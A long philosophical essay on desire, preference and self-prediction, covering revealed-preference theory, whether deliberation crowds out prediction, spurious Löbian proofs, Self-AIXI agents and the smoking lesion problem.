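A boy who takes the smaller of two apples because taking the larger would be rude may still want the larger one more. The economist Amartya Sen raised this kind of problem in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. He distinguished sympathy, where someone else's suffering makes us feel worse, from commitment, where we choose something we expect to leave us worse off than an available alternative. Economists who take every choice to show what a person wants, and then use what he wants to measure how well off he is, rule out commitment by definition.

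The usual reply is that utility covers manners and duty too, as it did for the soldier who dies for her comrades. Hausman similarly treats preferences as total comparative evaluations, which take account of everything relevant to a choice except beliefs and constraints. On this view, the boy prefers taking the smaller apple, all things considered, though he would enjoy the larger one more. The view is consistent, but anyone who holds it concedes Sen's point about welfare, because such a preference may be very weak evidence of what is good for the person who has it.

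Defining wants as dispositions to choose also risks emptying the claim that people do what they most want. *Dimensions of Desire* (2008), a blog essay, argues that the claim is either trivial or false. If we measure a desire's strength by its eventual effect on behaviour, the claim is true by definition, but we can't tell what someone most wants until they act. If we measure strength in some other way, people sometimes act against their strongest desire.

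The hypothetical-choice model partly escapes this dilemma. We can infer an agent's wants from some of its choices and use those wants to predict others, as we did with tea and juice, and the predictions could turn out wrong. But this requires the agent's choices to be fairly stable. If trivial changes in the situation would reverse them, as the essay suggests they often would, there may be no settled want for the choices to reveal.

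Manners cause another difficulty, which Sen discussed in later work. Suppose a guest never takes the largest apple on the plate. Offered a large and a medium one, he takes the medium. Offered a medium and a small one, he takes the small. We would conclude that he wants the small apple most, but if we offer all three, he takes the medium. As with Maurice's holidays, we can make his choices consistent by distinguishing "a medium apple" from "a medium apple when it is the largest on the plate". But his choices alone give us no reason to draw this distinction rather than some other. We draw it because we think he cares about being polite, so we have to guess at his motives before we can say what he chose between.

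### Wanting what no act could affect

Many wants have nothing to do with choices. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who may have preferred that Hillary Clinton be elected president in 2008, or that no hurricane hit Puerto Rico. He couldn't choose either outcome. We can imagine giving him control of the weather, but this would change his beliefs, as the offer of peace in Syria did.

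Other wants are a bigger problem for the model. Suppose I want a committee to decide in my favour regardless of what I do. Nobody can offer me this by letting me choose the decision, since a decision I chose wouldn't be independent of what I did. People also seem to wish they had never been born. A defender of the dispositional view can reply that these are only wishes and that wishing differs from wanting, or that the dispositions exist even here but reasonable people are unlikely ever to act on them.

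The first reply is fine for someone who wants only a theory of action. It doesn't help much with utility, because an agent can rank these outcomes alongside all others. I may care more about winning the committee's independent approval than about having coffee this afternoon, and Jeffrey's theory can represent that preference.

Galen Strawson went further and imagined creatures that can't act at all but are pleased by some things and displeased by others. He thought they would have desires. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, broadly agrees that wanting doesn't require a disposition to do anything. On the hypothetical-choice model, we would have to ask what these creatures would choose if they could act, and it is unclear why the answer should depend on their present feelings rather than on whatever we changed to make them able to act. If Strawson's creatures are possible and do want things,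 then wanting can't consist in being disposed to choose.

### Wanting to act and not acting

A smoker says she wants to stop, then lights another cigarette. In some cases of akrasia, a person acts against what she judges best. These cases fit the model, which identifies wants with dispositions to choose and not with judgments. The smoker judges it best to stop but wants the cigarette more. The harder cases are people who say they are acting against what they *want* most, which is impossible if wants are defined as dispositions to choose.

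The economist Bryan Caplan would say that the smoker is mistaken or insincere. He argues that if pointing a gun at alcoholics would make them stop drinking, they were able to stop all along and preferred not to. This test distinguishes the smoker from someone with Parkinson's disease, who can't stop his hands from shaking whatever the threat. But it shows only that a big enough incentive would change what she does. We would expect this if her desire to smoke is stronger than her desire to stop, but also if her desire to stop is stronger and a craving usually gets in the way.

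Like the smoker, a man who jogs every morning because he enjoys it would stop at gunpoint. If the threat lasted for months and then ended, he would probably be resentful and go back to jogging, while the smoker might be grateful and never smoke again. She might also have paid someone to lock up her cigarettes, but he would never pay someone to lock up his running shoes. So the two differ in many of their dispositions, though each chooses the habit every day when it is available.

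A supporter of the defining version can use some of these differences. On Monday the smoker would choose not to smoke on Friday, and on Friday she chooses to smoke, so by this definition she wants different things at different times. This describes her behaviour, but it doesn't explain why she regards Friday's choice as a failure and Monday's as what she really wants, and it doesn't allow that she could be right.

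We can allow for this possibility and still treat wants as dispositions. The defining version treats wanting like a cup's fragility. But a cup wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if you dropped it. According to lecture notes on Smith from MIT OpenCourseWare, dispositions are related to claims about what someone would do but probably shouldn't be identified with them. Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some assumptions behind the objections to the dispositional view. The smoker might have a stronger disposition to stop, which the craving blocks much as the padding keeps the cup from breaking.

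This saves the dispositional view but gives up the version that defines wants by choices. If a disposition can be present without the matching choice, then even someone who thinks wants are dispositions has to treat choices as evidence of them. We also need some other evidence that the craving is blocking a stronger want, or we could explain away any choice. The smoker's gratitude and her precautions are evidence of this sort, though not conclusive, since people can be grateful for a change they didn't want beforehand.

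### How the word "want" shifts

Some apparent conflicts between wanting and doing come from how we use the word "want". In *Desiderative Lockeanism*, Phillips-Brown describes Johnnie, who has to either mow the lawn or wash the dishes. He hates both chores but hates mowing less, so he heads to the shed for the mower. If someone asks whether Johnnie wants to mow the lawn, a friend can truthfully say no. If someone asks why he is going to the shed, the friend can truthfully say that he wants to mow the lawn, even though his beliefs and preferences are the same in both conversations.

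Phillips-Brown proposes that we say someone wants a thing when its expected utility is high enough, and that what counts as high enough depends on the conversation. The thing doesn't have to be the best option, so someone choosing between pizza, ramen and hot dogs can say that she wants to go to the ramen shop but wants to go to the pizzeria more.

A movable threshold doesn't explain every case. Mo, a runner, loves winning fairly but would rather lose than win by cheating. He knows that he can win his next race only by cheating, so he hardly trains. If someone asks whether Mo wants to win, both "of course" and "no" can be true answers, depending on whether the speakers have in mind a fair win or a dishonest one, the only kind he could get. Phillips-Brown therefore adds a set of possibilities that the speakers are considering. "Mo wants to win" is true if at least one way of winning in that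 set has an expected utility at or above the threshold. If a fair win has a utility of 10, a dishonest one −5, and the threshold is 5, the sentence is true when the set includes a fair win and false when it includes only dishonest wins.

Phillips-Brown acknowledges a technical problem here. Jeffrey's rule uses probabilities given that a proposition is true, and these may be undefined if the agent is certain that it is false. If Mo is certain that he can't win fairly, a fair win may have no defined expected utility. The explanation of what "want" means can still be broadly correct, but the usual mathematics doesn't fully support it.

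This helps with "I want to, but I won't". In his doctoral thesis, *What it means to want*, Phillips-Brown (2019) discusses someone who wants to stay home despite believing that it would ruin their career. He suggests that "I want to stay home" can be true because it reflects the pleasures of staying home and leaves out the career. Likewise, an agent that refuses the fourth slice of cake can truthfully say that it wants the cake, if the conversation is only about how the cake would taste. Its utilities don't change, and it has made no mistake about itself. But this can't fully explain the smoker, who may insist that she has taken everything into account and still wants to stop.

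People's choices can also show what they want more precisely than their words do. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown describe Millie, who is eating a cookie and says she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she leaves it there. On a strict reading of the dispositional view, if she wants to drink milk, she is disposed to do whatever she believes will result in her drinking milk, including drinking the spoiled milk. One might reply that she has this disposition but her fear of getting sick outweighs it. Grant and Phillips-Brown think it more natural to say that she was never disposed to drink spoiled milk, and that only certain ways of drinking milk would satisfy her. They don't think she spoke falsely, since she wouldn't have to take back "I want milk" if someone pointed out that she wanted fresh milk.

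The hypothetical-choice model handles Millie's case easily because it requires a full description of each outcome. It has more trouble with the variety of states that people call wants. These include a sudden craving for chocolate, a plan to emigrate that takes years of saving, a hope that nobody goes hungry, a desire to be rid of another desire, and a child's longing for a toy that bores her a minute after she gets it. A utility function can rank the outcomes of all these, but the ranking doesn't show which wants the person endorses or which would disappoint her if satisfied.

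### What economists need preferences to explain

Economists disagree about whether to treat a preference as a pattern of choice or as a mental state behind those choices. Hausman holds the second view, as do Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who argued in 2016 that preferences and beliefs are as real as the unobservable things in physics, such as electrons. Physicists learn about electrons from what their instruments record, but they don't think an electron is just a pattern in the records. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, also opposes recent attempts to revive the choice-based view.

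The disagreement is partly about explanation. If preferring tea just means being disposed to choose it, it seems empty to say that a woman took tea because she prefers it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a theory can explain things by unifying them, and gives the same reply to the related complaint that the choice-based view doesn't identify causes. On this view, we explain the woman's choice by showing that it fits a pattern with her other choices, including ones we haven't yet seen. That may be all an economist needs to work out how a tax will affect tea sales.

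A pattern of choices is less useful for predicting what people will do when their beliefs change. Suppose an investor has bought shares in one company every month for years, and then reads that the company is about to fail. To predict that he will stop, we need to know that he wanted the returns and bought the shares because he expected them to pay. Someone who holds Thoma's view can make the same prediction by including the investor's expectations in the description of his options. But the more we rely on what he believes and cares about to describe his options, the less we gain by refusing to treat his preferences as mental states too.

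The defining version therefore works only as a convention for using the word "preference". We can stipulate that an agent prefers one option to another if it would choose it, whether from duty, craving or anything else, when both options are described as the agent sees them. This is enough for the theorems of the previous section. But the defining version fails as an account of wanting in general, mainly because of the committee and the smoker. The revealing version can handle both, because it allows for wants that no choice would show and for choices that misrepresent a want.

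The revealing version leaves open what a want is, so it is compatible with a broad kind of dispositional view. Wanting something might be like being an extravert, which involves enjoying parties and making friends easily as well as accepting invitations. Someone would then want coffee if they had enough of a group of dispositions: to choose it, to be pleased at the thought of it, to notice the smell from a café and to be disappointed when the pot is empty. On this view, wanting is more than being disposed to choose, but it needn't be more than being disposed to choose, feel and notice in certain ways. An agent that can predict only its own choices would have good evidence of what it wants, but it could still be wrong.

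## Can an agent predict its own choice and still make it?

On the hypothetical-choice model, an agent can find out what it wants by predicting what it would take. But defining its wants as whatever it predicts it will take would be circular. Under that definition, if an agent always takes what it wants most, any prediction it makes will come true. If it predicts that it will take coffee, it wants coffee and therefore takes it. The same would happen if it predicted that it would take tea, or even that it would drink petrol. Nothing then determines which prediction the agent should make.

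The agent can avoid this circularity if it bases its prediction on something that the prediction doesn't affect. In the circular case, the agent takes whichever drink it predicts, so every prediction is correct. But suppose it takes whichever drink tastes best to it, and that is coffee. Then it will take coffee whatever it predicts, so only the prediction of coffee is correct, and the agent can work that out from its tastes.

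A prediction can also influence a choice without determining it. An agent that likes to stick to its plans might take coffee if it predicted coffee and tea if it predicted tea, but refuse petrol whatever it had predicted. It would then be right if it predicted either coffee or tea. If an agent enjoys proving predictions wrong, no prediction it makes about its choice will be correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a mapmaker with the same problem. He has to map a road that is still being built, and the builders will look at his map and build the road somewhere else.

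The survey also considers predictions made by someone else. Nobody can accurately predict a contrary agent and also tell it the prediction. But if an agent would go along with either of two predictions, the predictor can control it by choosing which one to announce. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) raises the possibility that we can't always predict a free agent, even if we have full information about it and it never chooses at random. The contrary agent is an easy example, though we could predict it correctly if we kept the prediction to ourselves. A self-knowing agent can't keep its own predictions from itself, so it can't be contrary about them.

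An agent can learn what it wants by predicting its own choice, but it can't rely on prediction alone to choose. Suppose it made every choice by first simulating that choice to find out what it wants. The simulated agent would have to run its own simulation before choosing, and so on without end. To reach a choice, the agent has to stop predicting at some point and compare the options.

### Does deciding leave room for predicting?

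Some philosophers think that nobody can decide whether to do something while also predicting whether they will. Wolfgang Spohn argued for a view of this kind in 1977, and Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) defended it against critics. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?* separates a weak version, on which someone who is choosing can't give any option a credence of 0 or 1, from a strong version, on which they can't give the options any credences at all. A self-knowing agent seems to violate both, because it can be certain that it will take the coffee.

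Spohn argues that an agent's bets on her own choice don't reveal a credence about what she will choose. Suppose a diner values a glass of red wine at $10 and a glass of white at $8, and we offer her bets that she will order the white. A bet that costs $97 and pays $100 would gain her $3, and white wine plus $3 is worth more to her than red, so she buys the bet and orders the white. She turns down a bet that costs $1 and pays $2, because white wine plus $1 is worth less to her than red. Normally, someone should buy the $97 bet only if they are at least 97 percent sure of winning, and the $1 bet if they are more than 50 percent sure. The diner buys the first and refuses the second because all that matters to her is whether the gain exceeds the $2 difference between the wines.

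Levi considers a bet that pays $100 if she orders the red, which she prefers. She should be willing to pay $99.99 for it, since she can order the red and collect. If her credence is the highest price she would pay divided by the prize, she must be certain that she will order the red. Under the weak version, white is then no longer a real option for her, and a theory of choice has nothing left to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has any credence in ordering the red that she could use to calculate expected utilities. He allows that she might have other kinds of credence, but thinks they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation.

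Rabinowicz objects that she may be willing to buy the bet and order the red without being willing to buy the bet on its own. If she has any doubt about what she will order, she may not want to risk $99.99 to gain one cent. Levi replies that she controls the order, so "buy the bet and order the red" is one of her options and she has no doubt about what she will order if she chooses it. This seems right, but it means the price measures her control over the order, not how likely she thought she was to order the red before we offered the bet.

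Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the assumption that credences are betting prices. He is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but the chance to win a million dollars by doing so might keep him awake with worry. Bets on one's own acts have the same problem, because placing the bet affects the act being bet on. Ramsey avoided this by starting with a proposition that the agent neither cares about nor controls.

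The remaining worry is Levi's, that certainty would leave her with no real choice. Hájek points out that she can be certain she will choose rationally before she has worked out which choice is rational. Even when she is certain she will order the red, she is still able to order the white. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, gives a useful account of this ability. A hiker at a junction has a choice because he would have taken a different path if his beliefs or desires had been different. Someone who falls out of a helicopter has no choice about hitting the ground, because he would hit it whatever he believed or wanted. On this account, choice is compatible with complete predictability. A self-knowing agent can be certain that it will take the coffee and still be free to take the tea, because it would take the tea if it wanted it more.

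An ideally rational agent may not need to deliberate at all. As Hájek notes, if it immediately sees which option is best, it has nothing to think over. It would then choose much as most of us would choose between a large pile of money and a small one, and the claim that deliberation excludes prediction wouldn't apply to it.

### An idle prediction

Spohn also argues that a prediction is no use in making the choice it predicts. Suppose you are wondering whether to get up, and you think you will probably stay in bed. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, asks how this could count for or against staying there. If you decided to get up because of the prediction, you would no longer have reason to believe it. James Joyce, who thinks people can have credences about their present choices, agrees that it is always a mistake to argue from "I will probably do this" to "I should do this".

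But a credence can be useless for one decision and still exist. Hájek imagines choosing between jobs at two universities. If one of them raised its offer by $10,000, you would naturally think that you were now more likely to accept it, even if you hadn't finished deciding. He also thinks that the gaps in credence that the strong version requires would be hard to confine to the agent's own choices. Suppose he is deciding whether to holiday in Italy or Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have one that she will worry either.

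Rabinowicz shows that the same can happen when the connection is less strict. Suppose the man thinks his wife has a 0.9 chance of worrying if he goes to Iraq and a 0.2 chance if he doesn't. He also thinks there is a 0.6 chance that he is going if she is worried, and a 0.04 chance if she isn't. If a is the probability that he goes and w the probability that she worries, then

a = 0.6w + 0.04(1 − w) and w = 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a).

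The only solution is a = 0.25 and w = 0.375. He never directly assigned a probability to his own choice, but his other credences require one. Rabinowicz adds that decision theory needs only the probabilities of the consequences given the acts, so a defender of the strong version can refuse to supply the other two.

On some theories, credences about one's own choice are part of deciding. Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a series of small adjustments to these credences. The agent begins with a credence for each option, calculates the options' expected utilities, and raises its credence in the ones that do better than its current mixture. It repeats this until its credences stop changing. In a simple choice between wines, its credence that it will order the better one rises almost to 1. Joyce similarly treats a half-formed intention as a belief about what one will do, which the agent can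 make true by acting on it.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a narrower version of the claim. They compare a deliberating agent to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning from one time to another, so we shouldn't rely on it yet. This comparison answers the complaint that credences can't simply vanish and come back, since any belief that takes time to update may have such a gap.

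Liu and Price's main argument is about how we answer questions about our own minds. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not about yourself. Similarly, if someone asks what you are about to do, you normally answer by considering what to do. Liu and Price imagine a guest whose landlady asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the question about today by deciding, but he can answer the one about tomorrow with a forecast. If her second question were whether he *expects* to order toast today, she would in effect be asking the same thing twice.

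He could have a phone that predicts his order while he makes up his mind, or he could remember what he thought an hour ago. Liu and Price accept that he can have credences while deliberating if we count these as his credences. They think much of the dispute is about words, and *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) says the same about Joyce's disagreement with the followers of Ramsey. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova accepts many of Hájek's criticisms but argues that he overlooks the most plausible version of the view and a deep puzzle behind it.

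Predicting an act differs from deciding to do it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a case in which neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you they will use it to send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go, but you haven't decided to. If you had decided, you would also expect to go, but that expectation would rest on your reasons for walking. A self-knowing agent can predict its choice from what it knows about itself and still make that choice because of what it knows about the drinks.

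### Choices that aren't on offer yet

Even if the strong version were true, it wouldn't refute the hypothetical-choice model. Spohn's argument about usefulness and Levi's about bets concern only the choice an agent is making now. According to Rabinowicz, most defenders of the view don't extend it to choices the agent will make later, and White points out that Levi emphasised this. The model relies mainly on predictions about choices that nobody has offered the agent. An agent that asks itself whether it would take coffee over tea, when no coffee is on offer, isn't deciding whether to take it.

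Rabinowicz raises a puzzle about what happens when the offer arrives. Suppose you predicted this morning, on good evidence, that you would take the coffee this afternoon. If you still remember the evidence, it is odd that you should have to give up the prediction just because someone has brought the coffee. He suggests that a defender of the strong version could divide the mind into a part that forms beliefs, which would keep the prediction, and a part that makes choices, which would ignore it. This is enough for the model, since the agent had already learned what it wanted.

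A more serious difficulty is that a person can answer a hypothetical question about her own choice in two ways. Asked whether she would take coffee or tea, she can predict from what she has done before, or she can imagine the offer and decide, as Savage's businessman did. An agent who knows herself gets the same answer either way. But a smoker asked on Monday whether she would accept a cigarette on Friday may weigh the reasons and say no, while her record suggests that she would accept. The model depends on what she would do, so she should be predicting, but she is deciding instead. How often people make this mistake is an empirical question.

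### The five-dollar bill and the ten-dollar bill

An agent that knows what it will do can have trouble working out what would happen if it did something else. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with an agent that cares only about money and is choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

Part of the trouble also arose for Jeffrey's rule in the case of Mo the runner, who was certain that he couldn't win fairly. If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, its probability of ending up with $5 given that it takes the $5 is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Rabinowicz suggests letting an agent have probabilities given an act without deriving them from this ratio. The act then has an expected utility, but not necessarily a sensible one.

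A stranger problem arises for an agent that can prove things about its own program. Suppose the agent is programmed to spend a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 would get it more money than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one, and the $10 otherwise. Since $10 is more than $5, we would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

Now let P be the sentence "If the agent takes the 5, it gets $5, and if it takes the 10, it gets nothing." The agent can reason as follows:

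1. If P has a proof that the search would reach, the agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half of P is true as well. In standard logic, a sentence of the form "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true.

The agent's four steps show that if P has a proof, then P is true, but nobody has yet proved P itself. By Löb's theorem, from 1955, if a system of logic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Even a system whose proofs we trust can therefore prove such a statement only about sentences that it can prove anyway. The agent's reasoning thus makes P provable, and if the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the 5.

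*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof, although every step is valid and P is true. Once the agent has taken the 5, it is equally true in this sense that if it takes the 10, it gets a million dollars. The agent's mistake is to use such sentences to decide what to do. Its reasoning is also a version of the circle we began with, since it takes the 5 because it believes P, and P is true because it takes the 5. Thinking longer wouldn't help, because none of its beliefs are false.

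We could change the program so that the agent searches for proofs of what it would get by taking each bill, starting with the shortest proofs, and then takes the better bill. In this simple world, it would quickly prove that taking the $10 bill gets it $10. But if we make the world harder to predict without changing what the agent receives, the spurious proof may become the shortest one.

Another idea is that a real agent is never completely sure what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This uncertainty gives every option an expected utility, but that utility can be misleading. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent judges that path by what would happen if it were malfunctioning, so it expects a disaster and keeps going left, even if the right-hand path is better.

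A better fix is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns from experience what the other options lead to. This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to act at random. Otherwise, it could treat the random acts as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent this is to have the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. The agent then gives up some self-knowledge, and the fix still fails in some cases. Suppose an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A single random theft might not hurt its chances, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. But if the agent learns from the theft that stealing is profitable and makes a habit of it, the interviewer won't hire it.

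People don't have this problem. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 might think that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still knows that taking the $5 would leave her with less money. She separates what the bill is worth from what taking it would imply about her. Savage's theory makes the same separation by describing each act by its consequence in each state of the world. But *Embedded Agency* argues that we can write down such a description because we are outside the problem and have already divided the world into the agent and everything else. An agent inside the world has to find that division for itself, and we don't yet know a general rule for doing so.

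This problem is manageable for the hypothetical-choice model, because we can describe the options when we ask the agent to choose. But it shows that self-knowledge isn't enough for good choices. The agent also has to evaluate the options it won't take without relying on the fact that it won't take them.

### Programs that learn to predict themselves

Some recent work in AI theory studies agents that choose partly by predicting their own behaviour. Most of it starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter designed. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. AIXI also treats itself as separate from its environment, so it never has to reason about its own program.

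AIXI plans by searching through its possible future actions. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its future actions instead. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, the agent assigns credences to many policies, or rules for acting, that it might be following, and raises its credence in those that predicted its past actions well. It estimates how much reward it would get from each possible next action if it then behaved as these policies predict, and takes the action with the highest estimate. So it chooses its next action and predicts the later ones, a combination Spohn and Levi could accept.

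*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people arguably plan this way too, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following. It studies Self-AIXI using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. The oracle avoids the endless simulations that reasoning about such programs would otherwise lead to.

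The original paper on Self-AIXI claimed that, under certain assumptions, the agent eventually does as well as AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) says that some of these assumptions were unjustified, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that Self-AIXI doesn't always converge to AIXI. The proof covers agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on a model of themselves after that. For any number of steps, there is an environment and a choice of initial credences for which the agent never learns to act like one that plans without limit.

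A simplified example shows how self-prediction can cause this. Suppose a machine pays $1 whenever the agent presses "up". Pressing "down" pays nothing until the tenth press in a row, which pays $1,000. An agent that chooses only its next press, and is almost certain that it will press "up" after that, sees no point in pressing "down". It presses "up", which makes it even more confident that it will keep pressing "up", so it never gets the $1,000 even though its predictions are accurate.

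*A Model-Free Universal AI* makes the agent occasionally act at random, much as *Embedded Agency* suggested for the two bills. It proves that, in the long run, this version of Self-AIXI performs within a small margin of the best possible, without the assumptions the paper criticises. These results are about agents that learn about themselves from their past actions. But a self-knowing agent could work out in advance that it would keep pressing "down" if it started, provided that it would.

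### Planning around one's own failings

Someone who knows he will choose badly later has to decide what to do about it now. White imagines a friend who has come into some money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that it would be better to save it, but says he is only making a prediction. His prediction may well be right, but it is somewhat evasive to forecast his choice when he could decide to save the money.

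Refusing to make such predictions would be a mistake too. In another of White's examples, you would like to phone your mother on Mother's Day, but you know from experience that you are likely to say something cruel. Phoning and being kind would be best, and you are able to do that. But since you probably wouldn't be kind, it may be better to send an email.

The philosopher Berislav Marušić would call this "epistemic evasion", because you are using evidence to settle something that is up to you. White replies that what you say on the phone will be up to you when you say it, but you can't settle it now, since you may abandon any resolution as soon as your mother asks about your love life. You can admit this and still accept that you would be to blame for what you said. Expecting to fail doesn't always excuse you from trying, either. A criminal outside a police station may expect to lose his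 nerve and walk out without confessing, but confessing could be so important that he should go in anyway.

All this fits the expected-utility rule. Suppose a kind phone call has a utility of 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −20. If you have a 0.3 chance of being kind when you phone, phoning has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11, so you should send the email. You should phone only if your chance of being kind is above 0.8.

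But the rule also seems to excuse some bad behaviour. Pierre has promised to keep a friend's secret, but he knows he is bad at keeping secrets. Suppose that keeping the secret for good has a utility of 10, telling it later −10, and telling it now −8, because he would at least get a laugh. If his chance of keeping it is below 0.1, telling it now has the highest expected utility. White thinks Pierre would be giving in to temptation early, and compares him to a dieter who eats a pizza today because he expects to break his diet soon anyway.

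The two cases differ in the reasons for the second-best option. You prefer the email to a cruel call because it spares your mother's feelings, which is no reason to prefer it to a kind call. Pierre prefers telling the secret now to telling it later because of the laugh. But the laugh is also a reason to tell the secret instead of keeping it, and he knows that his duty to his friend outweighs it. White concludes that when we expect to fail, we may choose a second-best option only if it is justified without counting reasons that also favor it over the best option but are outweighed. Without the laugh, telling the secret now is no better than telling it later, so Pierre has no good reason to tell it.

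Pierre might be justified in telling the secret now if he expected to reveal it later, when it would do his friend much more harm. The facts about his character are the same, but he would be trying to limit the damage. White admits that the rule would have no effect if all reasons came from a single value, such as total happiness. The rule also requires more information than the utilities contain. The −8 combines the betrayal and the laugh, and we have to separate them to know whether Pierre may act on it.

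The rule doesn't settle every case. Patty is giving up smoking, but she keeps a nearly full pack because she will probably start again and doesn't want to waste $10. Saving money is compatible with giving up for good, so the rule allows her to count it, but keeping the pack makes her more likely to smoke. White considers a further rule that would give less weight to the cost of failure when an act, such as throwing the cigarettes away, helps someone succeed. He isn't sure we need it, because expected utility may be enough. If stopping is worth $10,000 to Patty, she should throw the pack away even if this raises her chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point.

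## What happens in decision theory when an agent does not know its own wants?

An agent that already knows what it wants and what it will do learns nothing about itself by choosing. An agent that is unsure of its wants can learn about them from its choices, as when someone orders a third coffee and realises that she likes coffee more than she thought. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should consider, before it chooses, what a choice would teach it about its wants, and much of the disagreement depends on how well the agent knows itself.

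### The smoking lesion

The usual example is set in an imaginary world where some people have a lesion that causes cancer and also makes them more likely to smoke. Smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. For simplicity, everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Nora is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking has a utility of +10 for her, and cancer has a utility of −100. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she has the lesion if she smokes, and a 0.2 chance if she doesn't.

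Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. For Nora, smoking has an expected utility of 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70, and not smoking has −0.2 × 100 = −20, so under EDT she shouldn't smoke.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act by what it would cause and ignores what it merely indicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the act, and that CDT takes this dependence to be causal. Smoking can't give Nora the lesion, so she should use the same credence in the lesion for both options. If that credence is 0.5, smoking has an expected utility of 10 − 50 = −40 and not smoking has −50. Changing the credence shifts both numbers equally, so smoking is always better by 10.

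According to Schwarz (2021), in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, almost everyone thinks EDT gives the wrong advice here. Nora would give up a pleasure without becoming any safer. The philosopher David Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because an agent that follows it may avoid an act only to avoid the bad news that comes with it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think the complaint is fair but that Lewis's example doesn't prove it.

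EDT and CDT can agree even when an act is a symptom of something bad. Nora's credence that she has the lesion is 0.6 higher if she smokes than if she doesn't. Under EDT, this lowers the expected utility of smoking by 60, which outweighs the 10 she gains from smoking. If the difference in credence were less than 0.1, the reduction would be less than 10, and she should smoke under either theory.

### Noticing the urge

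The lesion most plausibly makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke. If so, Nora can check whether she has the urge before she decides.

Suppose half of all people have the urge. Of those with the urge, 7 in 8 smoke and 90 percent have the lesion. Of those without it, 1 in 8 smoke and 10 percent have the lesion. Within each group, smokers are no more likely than non-smokers to have the lesion. These figures agree with Nora's credences, because 7 in 8 smokers have the urge, so the share of smokers with the lesion is 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.8.

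Now Nora notices that she has the urge. Her credence in the lesion rises to 0.9 and stays there whether or not she smokes. Under EDT, smoking has an expected utility of 10 − 90 = −80 and not smoking has −90, so she should smoke. If she finds that she has no urge but would still enjoy a cigarette, the expected utilities are 0 for smoking and −10 for not smoking, so she should still smoke. This argument is called the tickle defence of EDT because any noticeable sign of the lesion, even a tickle, would be enough for it to work.

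Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that a rational agent always has something like a tickle as evidence. Such an agent acts on its beliefs and desires, so the lesion can make it smoke only by changing them. If the agent knows its beliefs and desires, it can't learn anything more about the lesion from smoking. Richard Jeffrey made a similar argument about the beliefs and desires an agent has when it finishes deliberating.

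Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, lists the assumptions Eells needs. The agent's choices must depend only on its beliefs, its desires and its deliberation, and the agent must know about all three. It must also think that any slips between its choices and its acts are unrelated to the thing it is worried about. Bas van Fraassen described a version of the lesion that affects whether people who intend to smoke actually do, which violates this last assumption. Even if Nora knew exactly what she wanted, smoking would then still be a sign of the lesion.

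Eells and Elliott Sober reply that an agent has less reason to use decision theory if such slips partly determine its acts. Armendt answers that even if the slips are related to the lesion, Nora's decision could still have plenty of influence. Ahmed replies more simply that if Nora can't be sure of carrying out her choice, she is choosing only to *try* to smoke. Once she knows her desires, trying isn't a sign of the lesion, so under EDT she should try. This seems right, which makes the assumption that she knows her desires the more doubtful one.

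### Agents that can't quite tell

In *Causal decision theory* (1981), Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also apply to partly rational agents, such as someone who "cannot quite tell the strengths of his beliefs and desires before he acts".

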